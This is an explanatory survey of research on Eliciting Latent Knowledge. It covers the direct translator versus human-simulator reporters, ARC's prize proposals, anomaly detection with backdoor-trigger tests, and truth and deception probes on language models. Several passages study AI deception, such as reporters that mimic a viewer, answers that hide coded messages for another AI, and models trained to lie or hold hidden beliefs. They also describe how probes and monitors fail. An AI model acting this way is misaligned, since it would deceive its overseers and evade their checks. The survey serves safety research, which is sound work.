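A direct translator needs human concepts clear enough to translate into, but people dispute the platitudes for many concepts. Christiano and colleagues avoid most of these disputes by restricting the problem to what they call narrow elicitation. The reporter has to be right only when the question already means something to the person asking and anyone who understood the situation would agree on the answer. The breaker can defeat a strategy only by finding a question of this kind that the reporter gets clearly wrong.

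For border cases, "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" replaces the question "Is it really an F?" with "Why does it look like one?". If someone replaces a chair at 7:05 with an exact copy, people may argue about what makes a chair the same chair, especially if the replacement happens one splinter at a time. But nobody who knew the facts would say that the chair looks the same because it has stood there undisturbed. Similarly, if an AI assembles a strawberry from atoms, it may be unclear whether the result counts as a strawberry, but clearly nobody picked it from a plant.

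"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" extends this treatment to a concept with no exact realizer. In its example, people who believe that miasma causes flu ask an AI that knows about viruses whether miasma was present at a party. If ten guests fell ill with flu afterward, Christiano and colleagues would want the AI to say yes, since something real produces the pattern that people explain by miasma. If a poisoner had targeted the guests instead, they would want it to say no. This is close to Lewis's near-realization, with the virus as the best available candidate. But they also say they would never accept a failure on miasma as a compelling counterexample, because the human concept doesn't specify enough to make the right answer unambiguous.

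"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" limits itself to plain questions partly because no proposal yet succeeds even on those. It also argues that plain answers may be enough for safety. If an AI keeps people alive, healthy and free to think, they can leave harder questions about what they want to their wiser future selves. In a future that is going well, it should be clear that people are alive and healthy, so any doubt about this would be a sign that something had gone wrong. Each generation of decision-makers could choose whom to trust next, and the AI would need to understand little more about their values than that they want to stay safe and keep their options open.

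This deals with disputed platitudes only as long as important decisions depend on clear cases. Christiano and colleagues describe a case in which they might not. Someone watches a ten-second advertisement that a brilliant marketer designed to make people love paperclips, and five years later decides to devote their life to making them. Every plain question about those years has a reassuring answer, because the person ate, slept, stayed healthy and thought things over. A truthful reporter could describe the advertisement's influence as chance, since the person has no concept for how it worked. As a partial remedy, they propose comparing the many versions of the person who might have watched other advertisements. If almost none of them came to love paperclips, the AI should not treat the one exception as a discovery about what the person values. They think this could work, but it would require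 the AI to answer questions about worlds that never happened, and they are unsure whether even a full solution to narrow elicitation would provide those answers.

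## 2022: objections and amendments to the direct translator

In a November 2022 forum post, a critic who approached ELK as a logician argued that the reporter could be useless even if engineers ruled out the human simulator. Training would then always produce a reporter that looks up each word in the predictor's internal state and truthfully reports what it finds there, but in the critic's view, nothing in that training would make it look up the right things.

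### A dictionary that fits every answer

In logic, an interpretation assigns each name a thing in a domain and each predicate a set of those things, which makes every sentence either true or false. The critic treated the teacher's training answers as the sentences and the predictor's internal states as the domain. Training then amounts to a search for an interpretation, in effect a dictionary, that makes the teacher's answers true. Only those answers shape the dictionary, because the predictor gives no feedback when its states are misread. People who translate between two human languages can check their work against both.

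Many dictionaries may fit. The critic called the unintended ones scrambled models (in logic, a model is an interpretation that makes a given set of sentences true). One of them might map "diamond" to the predictor's representation of eggs. To see how this could happen, suppose a vault holds a diamond and a jewelled egg. The predictor's variable d is 1 when the diamond is in the vault, and e is 1 when the egg is. The teacher watches the video and says whether the diamond is there.

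| Case | d | e | Teacher's answer | Using d | Using e | Using "d or e" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet night | 1 | 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Thieves take both in view of the camera | 0 | 0 | no | no | no | no |
| Thief leaves a perfect picture of the diamond | 0 | 1 | yes (wrong) | no | yes | yes |
| Thief takes only the egg, in view | 1 | 0 | yes | yes | no | yes |

If the training data contain only the first three cases, the dictionary that maps "diamond" to e matches every answer, while the intended dictionary misses one because the thief fooled the teacher. Training would therefore select the dictionary that points to the egg. The resulting reporter would not simulate anyone. It would truthfully report something the predictor has inferred, but about the wrong object.

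The fourth case rules out e. The critic agreed that more data often helps like this, since accidental correlations eventually break down and few things in the physical world have exactly the same structure. But extra questions add nothing if their answers follow from earlier ones. An interpretation that makes a set of sentences true also makes all their logical consequences true, so a scrambled dictionary that passes the earlier questions passes these too. And the entry "d or e" matches all four answers, including the mistaken one.

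A simplicity penalty can remove that entry. Suppose each disagreement with the teacher adds 1 to the loss and each variable in a dictionary entry adds λ. Then d has a loss of 1 + λ and "d or e" has a loss of 2λ, so training selects d if λ is greater than 1. With three mistaken labels of this kind, λ would have to be greater than 3. The penalty works here because the diamond corresponds to a single variable. Like the complexity penalty in the ELK report, it would favour the wrong candidate if the correct entry were long enough.

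The critic worried most about a reporter that builds its dictionary to fit each answer. Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem implies that every consistent set of sentences in first-order logic has an interpretation that makes them all true, and logicians have procedures for constructing one. The critic's "Gödelizer" works out what the teacher would answer, then constructs or searches for an interpretation of the predictor's state that makes this answer true. In the vault, if the teacher would say yes, the Gödelizer can pick any variable that equals 1, perhaps one for whether the lights are on, and let "the diamond is in the vault" mean that. If the teacher would say no, it picks a variable that equals 0. It can use a new dictionary for every question. A penalty on computing time might encourage it to reuse dictionaries, but the critic thought it would be hard to make it settle on one.

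A Gödelizer gives the same answers as the human simulator, so its second step seems unnecessary. The critic admitted that the design seems contrived, but suggested that a model might learn to generate suitable dictionaries without simulating the teacher first, and left this as a question for research. Even if no one ever trains a Gödelizer, the example shows that requiring answers to be true of the predictor under some interpretation or other is not enough.

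Putnam drew the same conclusion about language and the world, though the critic argued from Gödel's theorem and did not mention him. The parallel is close only when the reporter is free to choose its dictionary. A fixed entry such as e can turn out to be wrong in a new case, whereas no new case could count against Putnam's reshuffled language. A simplicity penalty is a crude version of Lewis's preference for natural referents.

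The critic's remedy was to train the reporter to match the judgments of interpretability experts who look inside the predictor. Engineers would choose a part of the network, ask the reporter what it represents, and grade the answer against that of an expert who had examined the same part. They would include small parts as well as large ones, hoping that the reporter would learn the experts' methods. The critic conceded that interpretability would have to advance a long way first, and that the reporter would also copy any systematic mistakes the experts made.

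Another suggestion was to track when each internal term arose. The critic took this idea from causal theories of names, on which "Neptune" refers to the planet that astronomers named in 1846. If engineers control the order of the training data, they can watch for when the network forms a new term and use the timing to interpret it. For example, if the egg first appears in the vault's footage in the second month, a variable that was already tracking something in the first month cannot have arisen to represent the egg. Timing is less useful against the human simulator, because the diamond and the appearance of a diamond enter the footage together. The critic also worried that a network might reorganise itself so abruptly that the record would be lost.

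Even a correct dictionary can miss a distinction that matters. The critic imagined people guarding a lump of jadeite in 1763, a century before anyone discovered that "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. The predictor predicts that a chemical process will turn the jadeite into nephrite. When the people ask whether the jade will still be in the vault, the reporter truthfully answers yes. The critic wanted the reporter to check each answer under every way people might later refine the word. Here the answer depends on which mineral "jade" comes to mean, so the reporter should warn that it is leaving out a distinction people cannot yet understand. The critic feared that more powerful predictors would trigger this warning increasingly often, in exactly the cases where they went beyond human expertise.

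### The ELK prize

Earlier in 2022, ARC had invited the public to propose solutions, offering up to $50,000 for a strategy. It received 197 proposals in January and February, and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. To win a prize, a proposal had to overcome the counterexamples ARC had already listed, so a winner could still fail on a new one. ARC described new counterexamples to all the main families of winning proposals, though it was not sure that every counterexample was computationally feasible.

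Some contestants noted that when a safe diamond and a stolen one produce the same video, only the direct translator gives different answers in the two cases. So they proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary more or depend more on the predictor's state.

A reporter can collect this reward by using the predictor's state as a random seed, an arbitrary number from which a program generates random choices. Suppose a viewer would give a 10 percent chance that the diamond was gone. The reporter scrambles the predictor's state into a digit from 0 to 9 and answers "gone" if the digit is 0. Its answers now differ between situations with identical videos, but they are unrelated to whether anyone stole the diamond. ARC considered this strategy too close to a counterexample it had already listed, so the best of these proposals received only honourable mentions.

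The largest group of prizewinners proposed that the reporter's answers should be useful to another AI, which might have to guess the predictor's internal state from them. Random answers would be little help with that. But a reporter could hide messages for the other AI in its choice of words, or in its answers to questions that people cannot check. Contestants tried to prevent this by restricting the form of the answers and requiring them to be consistent. ARC replied that a consistent story about the world still leaves many details open, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon, and the reporter could use these details as a code. Whether someone has tampered with the camera can be one of these details, because successful tampering leaves no evidence in the video.

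Abram Demski's winning proposal comes closest to testing a concept's role. Engineers choose a question and a new answer, then make the smallest change to the predictor's state that gets the reporter to give that answer. They recompute everything downstream and ask the reporter other questions. For example, if the new answer is that the diamond is gone, the scale should now read zero. A person then judges whether the answers are plausible together.

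ARC imagined a reporter that passes this test by monitoring one part of the predictor's computation, called the signal. While the signal looks normal, the reporter simulates a viewer. If someone has altered the signal, the reporter interprets the alteration as a coded message, such as "suppose the diamond has gone", and answers as a person imagining that would. Writing the message takes a smaller change than realistically removing the diamond from the predictor's state, so the engineers' search selects the message. The reporter's answers then include all the expected consequences, because it derives them from human beliefs.

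In the terms used for role definitions, the signal is a gerrymandered realizer, although ARC does not make the comparison. Requiring real causation does not exclude it, because altering the signal does change the other answers. But the effect passes through the reporter instead of the predictor's model of the vault. A rule that each answer must depend on a fixed set of the predictor's variables could forbid this. ARC doubted that such a rule could work in general, because a predictor might store a list of claims about the world with no fixed place for any kind of fact.

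The table gives four other families of proposals.

| Proposal | Why it might favour the direct translator | ARC's counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Penalise large changes of answer when the predictor's state changes only slightly | As a thief puts up a fake screen faster and faster, the simulator's answer flips once the camera misses the movement | A predictor that stores sentences can reverse a fact by inserting "not" |
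| Limit how many of the predictor's variables the reporter reads | The simulator needs the video, while the translator needs earlier results | Sometimes fewer variables reveal what a viewer will believe than what is true |
| Compress the predictor's state so that it no longer reveals the video | The simulator loses its input | The compressor can simulate the viewer and store only the conclusions |
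| Train reporters for a series of gradually stronger predictors | A small update to a translator is easier than a switch to simulation | The predictor may add a completely new way of predicting, which is easier to cover by simulation |

### Thinking through a copy of the human

Another family of proposals tries to make translation useful to the predictor itself. One version, from February 2022, assumes a perfect copy of the data labeler's reasoning. The predictor runs for n steps, and a share p of them must be given to this copy. The predictor first works alone for (1 − p)n/2 steps, and an encoder writes the predictor's conclusions into the human copy as beliefs. The copy reasons for pn steps, a decoder carries the results back, and the predictor uses the remaining steps to finish its forecast. With p = 1/3, each of these three stages takes a third of the steps. The encoder then writes the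 final state into the human copy again, and a reporter reads the answer from the copy's beliefs.

The copy provides some useful reasoning if the encoder truthfully conveys the situation, but its steps are wasted if the encoder only simulates a viewer, because they give the predictor nothing it had not already computed. Training randomly varies p and the time of the handover so that the encoder cannot be truthful when the copy has to help with the forecast and deceptive when the reporter is about to read it. After training, engineers can set p to 0, so the copy need not slow the predictor down.

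The proposal's designer reported a colleague's counterexample, in which the encoder shows the human copy accurate footage from imaginary extra cameras. The copy would reason well from this footage in every training case, but a clever enough thief could fool the imaginary cameras too. ARC described a stranger possibility, in which the encoder invents a world where a computer in the corner is running a calculation the predictor needs and a great deal depends on the result. The copy would then spend its time on the calculation, and its beliefs would have almost nothing to do with the vault. In both cases the human copy does useful work without holding the beliefs that a translator would give it. The designer estimated a 90 percent chance that every simple design has a counterexample.

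### If the search could run by itself

A response to ARC's request for feedback, also from February 2022, examines what would follow if someone solved ontology identification. It considers a method that takes a predictor and correct answers to easy cases and returns a reporter, with two guarantees.

- **Safety.** The reporter never answers yes when the true answer is no.
- **Generalization.** It answers yes in at least one case outside the easy set.

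Together, these guarantees let us apply the method repeatedly. Any new yes must be correct, so we can add it to the training data as if a person had labeled it and run the method again. If the true answer is yes in 30 cases outside the easy set, at most 30 rounds will find them all, and the answer in every remaining case is no. We would then have a perfect oracle for the question, built from a small set of easy answers. The argument assumes that in every round someone can find a predictor whose computation contains what the next reporter needs.

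The response argues that this is suspicious because how we extend a concept depends on what we value. Suppose surgery turns a dog into its exact mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ works, but the dog will starve because it can no longer digest any food on Earth. We would not want a reporter to call the dog healthy, but we would not care if someone mirrored the diamond. The training data contain only answers to factual questions, so it is hard to see how the method could learn that mirroring matters for dogs and not for diamonds. The authors had hoped to prove that such a method is impossible, but did not find a proof.

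Several readers thought the argument relied on cases that ELK excludes. One pointed out that a reporter may answer "ambiguous", and that a planner can choose actions for which the answer is a clear yes. Another noted that the argument assumes suitable predictors exist for every enlargement of the easy set, which becomes less plausible as the set grows to include cases where the question has no clear meaning. A third suggested that the process might stop at a smaller set of cases that clearly resemble the original ones.

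The authors replied that a method must know a lot about our values to stop in the right place. Someone who has never heard of molecular handedness would see nothing ambiguous about the mirrored dog. This is a strong objection to a method that must recognise every doubtful case on its own. It does not show that narrow elicitation is impossible, because the owner could still ask whether the dog will be able to eat and get a plain answer.

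### Asking whether the reason is normal

By the end of 2022, ARC had moved to a question that does not seem to require translation. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* starts with cases in which the diamond looks safe and really is. Researchers look for an explanation of why the predictor's computation produces this appearance, then ask whether the same explanation applies when the diamond looks safe in a new case. They don't need to know which part of the explanation is about the diamond.

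Suppose the explanation is that the camera picks up light from an arrangement of atoms that stays the same from one frame to the next. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture does not change, but the explanation no longer applies because the atoms were replaced. ARC thought the explanation would fail even if the replica were perfect to the last atom. Diamonds normally last because small disturbances do not affect them, whereas here a huge disturbance happened to leave everything as it was. Checking whether the usual explanation still applies resembles the philosophers' repair for mimics, which adds causal history to the role.

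A real predictor will have many reasons for expecting the diamond to look safe, and nobody knows in advance which of them are bad. In the simplest case the reasons are separate, and reason k accounts for a share pₖ of the training cases in which the diamond looks safe. Researchers choose a small number ε that is larger than the total share of bad reasons. They call a set of reasons S plausibly good if

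Σ pₖ (over the reasons in S) ≥ 1 − ε

A new case counts as suspicious if at least one plausibly good set fails to account for it. The table applies this rule to two invented training sets, with ε set to 0.1 percent.

| Why the diamond looks safe | Frequent robberies | Rare robberies |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 95% | 99.91% |
| A defence stops the thief | 4.95% | 0.04% |
| Someone tampers with the sensors | 0.05% | 0.05% |

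When robberies are frequent, a plausibly good set can leave out tampering but not defence, so the method flags only tampering. When they are rare, the set can leave out either, so the method also flags a successful defence. ARC regarded this as a serious problem for an AI that is supposed to protect the diamond in new ways. It matters less if people only want a warning, for example that a model which behaved well in training has begun to act for a different reason.

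The method also depends on how researchers are allowed to divide an explanation. If they could assemble reasons case by case, they could include or omit any new case at will, and the test would be meaningless. ARC therefore wanted the parts of an explanation to behave like terms in a sum. This is another restriction against gerrymandering, applied to reasons instead of variables.

To stop the method from flagging new defences, ARC suggested using two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. Their readings normally agree because both depend on the diamond, and this is still the reason when a new defence keeps the diamond in place. A thief who tampers with both sensors can reproduce each reading, but the diamond is no longer the reason they agree. Researchers would therefore look for the earliest point at which the causal histories of the two readings meet. This again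 defines the diamond's safety by its role, as the usual common cause of what the camera and the plate show. ARC thought the idea plausible for simple kinds of explanation but set it aside until it had a better account of explanations in general.

ARC proposed several tests but reported no results. In the simplest, an attacker trains a model to behave normally on clean data but to output large numbers when the input contains a hidden trigger. The detector receives the clean data and a new input, and must determine whether the trigger caused a large output. Another test uses a language model that writes a story in which a character gets a fact wrong. The detector must distinguish cases where the model lacks the fact from cases where it has the fact but represents the character as ignorant.

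A third test uses a 100 × 100 grid in the Game of Life, with sensors at (25, 25) and (75, 75). A glider, a small pattern that moves diagonally, takes 200 steps to travel between them. In training, whenever the second sensor detects a live cell exactly 200 steps after the first, a single glider has passed both. The detector has to flag cases where two separate gliders produce the same timing by coincidence. ARC expected that ordinary training on labeled examples could solve such toy problems, because the direct translator should be no harder to learn than the simulator. It thought solving them by anomaly detection would be more difficult, but hoped that approach would be more likely to carry over to harder cases.

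The approach still lacked an adequate definition of an explanation, and ARC thought there was a good chance that finding explanations for large models would be impossible. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, published in December 2022, acknowledges that the plan effectively requires progress in interpretability. The logician had reached a similar conclusion about ELK a month earlier. In April and May 2025, David Matolcsi published three posts on obstacles in ARC's agenda, including one on finding explanations and one on anomaly detection. *Returning to ARC* warns of a significant risk that current alignment research will not scale to superhuman AI. It also argues that training on behaviour, however it is arranged, cannot penalise a model for seeking reward or scheming, so researchers would still need to examine why a model behaves well.

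## 2022 onwards: finding truth in a language model by its consistency

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, December 2022) presented a method for reading answers from a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes a text. A model that learns by predicting human writing may repeat a common misconception even if its activations distinguish true statements from false ones. Burns and colleagues wanted to find that distinction without labels, since human labels can be wrong. They treated this as an experimental version of the worst-case problem that Christiano and colleagues had posed.

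Burns and colleagues' method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), uses the fact, known in advance, that "yes" and "no" cannot both be the right answer to a clear question. They expected few features in a language model other than truth to behave this way.

### A loss function for truth

The researcher writes out each yes-no question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and records the model's activations for both texts. The most obvious difference between the texts is the last word. To remove its effect from the activations, she subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from those of each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts.

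Next she trains a probe, a small separate program that reads the activations. It takes a weighted sum of them and converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations. Write p⁺ for the probe's value on the "Yes" text and p⁻ for its value on the "No" text. Training looks for the direction that minimises the average, over all questions, of

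[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two values sum to one. A probe that always output ½ would also make it zero, so the second term penalises the smaller value. The total is zero only when one value is 0 and the other is 1. The table shows the calculation for two invented questions.

| Question | p⁺ | p⁻ | First term | Second term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is Paris in France? | 0.9 | 0.2 | (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 | 0.2² = 0.04 | 0.05 |
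| Is seven an odd number? | 0.6 | 0.3 | (0.6 − 0.7)² = 0.01 | 0.3² = 0.09 | 0.10 |

The loss is the average, 0.075. A probe that always output ½ would have a loss of 0.25. To get an answer, the researcher averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which gives 0.85 for Paris and 0.65 for seven. Both are above ½, so both answers are yes.

Burns and colleagues do not mention Ramsey sentences, but their loss function amounts to the Ramsey sentence "There is a direction whose values for a statement and its negation sum to one and are not both near one half." Its only anchor terms are negation and some arithmetic. Lewis had warned that a role described in purely logical vocabulary is very easy to fill.

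A perfect probe for falsehood has a loss of zero, just like a perfect probe for truth, so the loss doesn't show which one a researcher has found. In their tests, Burns and colleagues chose whichever reading gave the higher accuracy, which requires labels. They suggested that conjunctions could identify the right reading without labels. The probe sorts statements into two groups, one true and one false. If a researcher joins a statement from each group with "and", the result must be false, so the group the probe puts it in is the false one. This is similar to using anchored examples to distinguish red from green, except that the anchor is a word of logic.

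"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested CCS on six models, including T5 and GPT-J, with ten datasets of questions about topics such as the sentiment of reviews and common sense. One model had been trained on most of the datasets, and CCS averaged 71.2 percent accuracy on the other five. Asking the models directly, with a correction for any bias towards one answer, gave 67.2 percent, and a probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7 percent. Directions found on one task also worked on others, and one found using only Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8 percent across the datasets.

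In another test, the researchers put incorrectly answered questions at the start of the prompt. The accuracy of one model's direct answers, UnifiedQA's, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while that of CCS rose from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. This suggests that the model can represent a correct answer while giving a wrong one. But the researchers noticed that correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the prefix may have lowered accuracy simply by being unusual. They had no test in which a model actively lied.

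### Any feature will do

A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the consistency conditions do not single out truth. Take any yes-no feature of the questions, and let h be 1 for questions that have it and 0 for the rest. Now suppose a probe outputs h for the "Yes" text and 1 − h for the "No" text. The two terms of the loss are

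[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0 and min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

For example, let h be 1 if the question mentions a number. The probe's answers are then that Paris is not in France and that seven is odd. Its loss is zero, lower than the 0.075 of the probe that got both answers right.

A second theorem applies to uncertain probes. It uses a corrected loss whose second term is min(p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺, 1 − p⁻)², because the original term favours low values for no good reason. To make the probe in the table deny that seven is odd, we replace 0.6 and 0.3 with 0.4 and 0.7, which leaves the first term at 0.01 and the second at 0.09. In the same way, we can make any probe give any answers we like without changing the loss.

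These constructed probes are gerrymandered realizers. Like Newman's relations, they exist because nothing restricts how we may build them. As Farquhar and colleagues point out, the theorems do not show that a real network contains such a direction, or that training would find it. To meet the first condition, the unwanted feature has to reverse when "Yes" changes to "No". A direction that represented only whether a question mentions a number would fail, because it would have the same value for both texts.

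Experiments showed that contrast-consistent search (CCS) can find unwanted features instead of truth. Farquhar and colleagues took film reviews and asked whether each was positive or negative. They added the word "Banana" to the end of half the prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the rest. They then trained 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, on the activations of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many of the probes identified the added word perfectly.

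Next they gave the prompts a character called Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies. Each prompt stated Alice's opinion of the review, again chosen at random. The probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Probes on a model trained to follow instructions were less affected, but they also predicted Alice's opinion once the prompt repeated it several times.

In a subtler version, the prompt didn't state Alice's answer to the question, but its examples showed that she answers correctly except when a text is about a company, because she dislikes capitalism. On texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes predicted the answer Alice would give. They did well on other topics, so they had not simply failed to learn.

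Unlike the constructed probes, these directions are rival realizers. The experimenters planted the cues but did not build the directions to fit the loss. Training found them in the network, where they met the consistency conditions as well as truth did. It is less clear what they track. Farquhar and colleagues note that the direction in the first Alice experiment might record only whether the word for her opinion matches the answer at the end.

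Lewis's preference for natural candidates would not have helped here, at least if a natural feature is one that stands out in the activations. Principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which data vary most, ignores consistency, yet it scored 70.1 percent in the original tests, almost as high as CCS. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods also agreed on individual questions more often than their accuracies would predict. CCS therefore seems to find whatever is most prominent once the difference between "Yes" and "No" is removed. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) identifies the method's assumption that the most prominent remaining feature is knowledge.

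Burns had suggested that only a few features would be as consistent as truth, so researchers could list them and pick the right one. Farquhar and colleagues disagreed, because representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict text from the internet. Each of these sets of beliefs is roughly consistent, and so are the beliefs of the viewer that the human simulator imitates. Farquhar and colleagues therefore expected additional consistency conditions to exclude features such as bananas and sheds, but not other people's opinions.

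Later researchers developed a more demanding kind of coherence. The algorithm in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) searches for a set of answers instead of a direction in the activations. The model first labels every example itself, and the algorithm removes contradictions. It then divides the examples into groups, trains the model on all but one group, and uses the result to relabel the group it left out. After many rounds, each answer should be predictable from the others. Wen, Ankner and colleagues, including Burns, report that on identifying common misconceptions, checking mathematics, and judging which replies are helpful, this method does about as well as training on human labels.

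*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers an explanation that treats coherence as the joint probability a pretrained model gives to a set of its behaviours. Pretraining on vast amounts of text makes that probability a good guide to which answers belong together, so the full process is not really unsupervised. In terms of role definitions, human writing supplies the missing anchors. But people can also be wrong in coherent ways, and the method has been most convincing on questions that people can already answer.

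### Four conditions for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose a fuller role. They look for an internal representation that can "fruitfully play the role of belief", and theirs is one of the few works in this area to state the method openly. They cite Ramsey and Lewis for their work on attributing beliefs to an agent, not for their work on defining theoretical terms. They set four conditions, which a representation can meet to varying degrees.

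**Accuracy** requires the representation to be mostly right about settled facts that the model should know. This excludes the banana direction. The requirement is related to the principle of charity, which says that we can interpret a speaker only by assuming that most of their beliefs are true. Many rival representations also meet it, because we can check accuracy only on uncontroversial questions, where "true" coincides with "true and easy to verify online" and "believed by most Westerners".

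The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann had earlier tested probes that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained to recognise true statements. The training sentences included ones such as "Paris is the capital of France", but none contained "not". When Levinstein and Herrmann tested the probes on negated sentences about common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent.

**Coherence** requires beliefs to obey logic and probability, at least roughly. They should also stay the same when a sentence is rephrased, and extend to combinations of sentences. A model that believes the cup is to the right of the dog should believe the dog is to the left of the cup. This requirement excludes probes that respond to a sentence's wording, but not the set of sentences that are true in some imaginary world, because that set is also perfectly coherent.

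**Uniformity** requires one way of reading the representation to work on every subject, from cities to arithmetic. It rules out using a separate direction for each subject, even if each direction tracks the truth there. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this condition is there for the benefit of researchers. A researcher who has checked a probe on easy subjects can use it on hard ones only if the model represents truth the same way in both.

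**Use** requires the model to use the representation as a person uses a belief, to determine its output. This excludes information that is present in the activations but doesn't affect the output. Researchers can test for use by altering the activations. For example, if a model recommends taking an umbrella on a rainy day and they push its representation of "umbrellas keep people dry" towards false, it should recommend something worse.

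The first condition concerns how the representation relates to the world, while the last requires the model to use it in its computation. CCS imposes only a small part of the second condition. Use is the hardest condition to check because we do not know how a model combines its beliefs with everything else it computes. An honest model and a deceptive one, for example, both do better with true beliefs but write different things.

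Even the use condition does not by itself exclude a representation of what Alice thinks, because a model would probably use that representation when writing her next answer. The accuracy condition would exclude it, but only on questions where we know she is wrong. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that there may be nothing in a language model that meets all four conditions. If so, they think it would be much less useful to say that the model has beliefs.

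### Models with a second persona

To test probes properly, researchers need models that give wrong answers while still representing the right ones. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built 96 such models for *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* by training eight models, the largest with 12 billion parameters, separately on each of twelve datasets. A quirky model answers correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and makes a systematic mistake when it contains "Bob". On the addition dataset, a model prompted with "Bob" accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so it rejects 24 + 13 = 37 and accepts 24 + 13 = 47.

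The main test trains a probe on Alice's easiest questions and applies it to Bob's hardest. In the training cases, the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so a probe could learn to predict either, and only Bob's cases show which one it learned.

Mallen and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true example above a random false one, which is 0.5 for guessing. A probe trained to predict Bob's own answers scored 0.53 against the truth, and one trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts scored 0.87. The best transferred probe, trained with correct labels and pairs of "yes" and "no" texts, scored 0.79, recovering about 75 percent of the gap between those two scores. It recovered 89 percent when it did not also have to generalize from easy to hard questions.

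CCS recovered 54 percent. When Mallen and colleagues trained it on all the examples, including Bob's, this fell to 15 percent, even though it was supposed to have the advantage of learning from unlabeled data. It also recovered nothing from one model when the wording of the questions varied. But CCS probes rarely switched to predicting Bob's answers. Probes trained with labels sometimes did in the later layers, close to the output, and were more reliable in the middle layers.

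The team also tried simple anomaly detection. They recorded the outputs of probes in every layer on Alice's easy questions, then flagged cases where the outputs were statistically unusual. This separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95. Unlike ARC's proposal, this method uses no explanation of the model's behaviour.

These results are good evidence that a model can keep a representation of the right answer while giving a wrong answer. They are weaker evidence about deception. Some of the datasets ask what Bob thinks, so an answer that is false about the world may correctly answer the question. The models had also learned most of the relevant facts before they learned Bob's mistakes.

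### How far truth probes transfer

Recent results on uniformity are mixed. In Llama-3.1-8B, *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained on simple statements also worked on statements joined by "and" and, somewhat less well, on those joined by "or". *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) tested three models, including Llama-3.1-8B, and found that probes trained on one task generally failed on others. When the researchers forced each probe to rely on few activations, the probes for different tasks used almost entirely different ones.

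Part of the disagreement may be about which layers to probe. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple factual statements at each layer of a model. From the fourth layer on, the probes were almost perfect on these statements. But between the fourth and tenth layers, they had an AUROC of about zero on negated statements, meaning they consistently ranked false statements as more likely to be true than true ones. The problem disappeared in the middle layers. A high score on the kind of statements used in training therefore does not show whether a probe has found truth or a feature that reverses under negation.

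Good transfer can also mislead. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe to detect lies about one subject, such as geography, and the probe then detected lies about science and history perfectly. The model had only 1.5 billion parameters, and each subject had only 12 facts. The same template prompted the lies in every subject, and the paper warns that the probe may have learned to detect that template instead.

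Much of the newer research aims to detect deception rather than truth in general. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) studies Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters and describes probes that score above 0.96 on clean tests but are very fragile when the style or setting changes. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) argues for separate probes for particular kinds of deception. This would give up uniformity, and someone would have to know which kind of deception to expect.

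In the broadest test of stronger models, *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) compared four lie detectors on 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters. When a prompt told the models to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. Cooney also trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs and used their written reasoning to verify these beliefs. Every detector that relied on activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models. A judge that read the reasoning still had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but it had an advantage because the verification favoured beliefs that show up in that reasoning.

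Probes can also still track a speaker's opinion, such as Alice's, instead of the truth. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) asked three models to play characters who reject established facts, such as a conspiracy theorist. They tested on 8,916 responses whether eight existing probes would flag the falsehoods or follow the character's beliefs. Many probes failed, particularly when they had to distinguish correct from incorrect answers given by the same character. The researchers recommend training data in which truth does not coincide with other concepts.

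*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows why such data matter even when the model represents the truth. It examines probes trained only on cases where the model complies with its instructions. These cases cannot distinguish the truth from the answer the instructions prescribe. A simple probe could still recover the truth from the activations, but nothing in the training examples favors the truth over the prescribed answer.

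## 2023 onwards: matching concepts to activations by intervention

A probe can find information that a network never uses. Suppose the toy network for the vault has a fifth variable, h₅, that copies the diamond variable h₃ but affects neither the predicted glint nor the predicted scale reading. A probe that reads h₅ will always be correct about whether the diamond is on the plinth, but if an engineer sets h₅ to 0, both predictions stay the same. So h₅ does not play the diamond's role, even though it correlates with the diamond.

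Herrmann and Levinstein's use condition rules out such a variable. A group at Stanford University had already developed a general test for use. The group writes a short algorithm in human terms, guesses which part of the network corresponds to each of its variables, makes matching changes to the algorithm and the network, and checks whether the results agree.

### Swapping values between two runs

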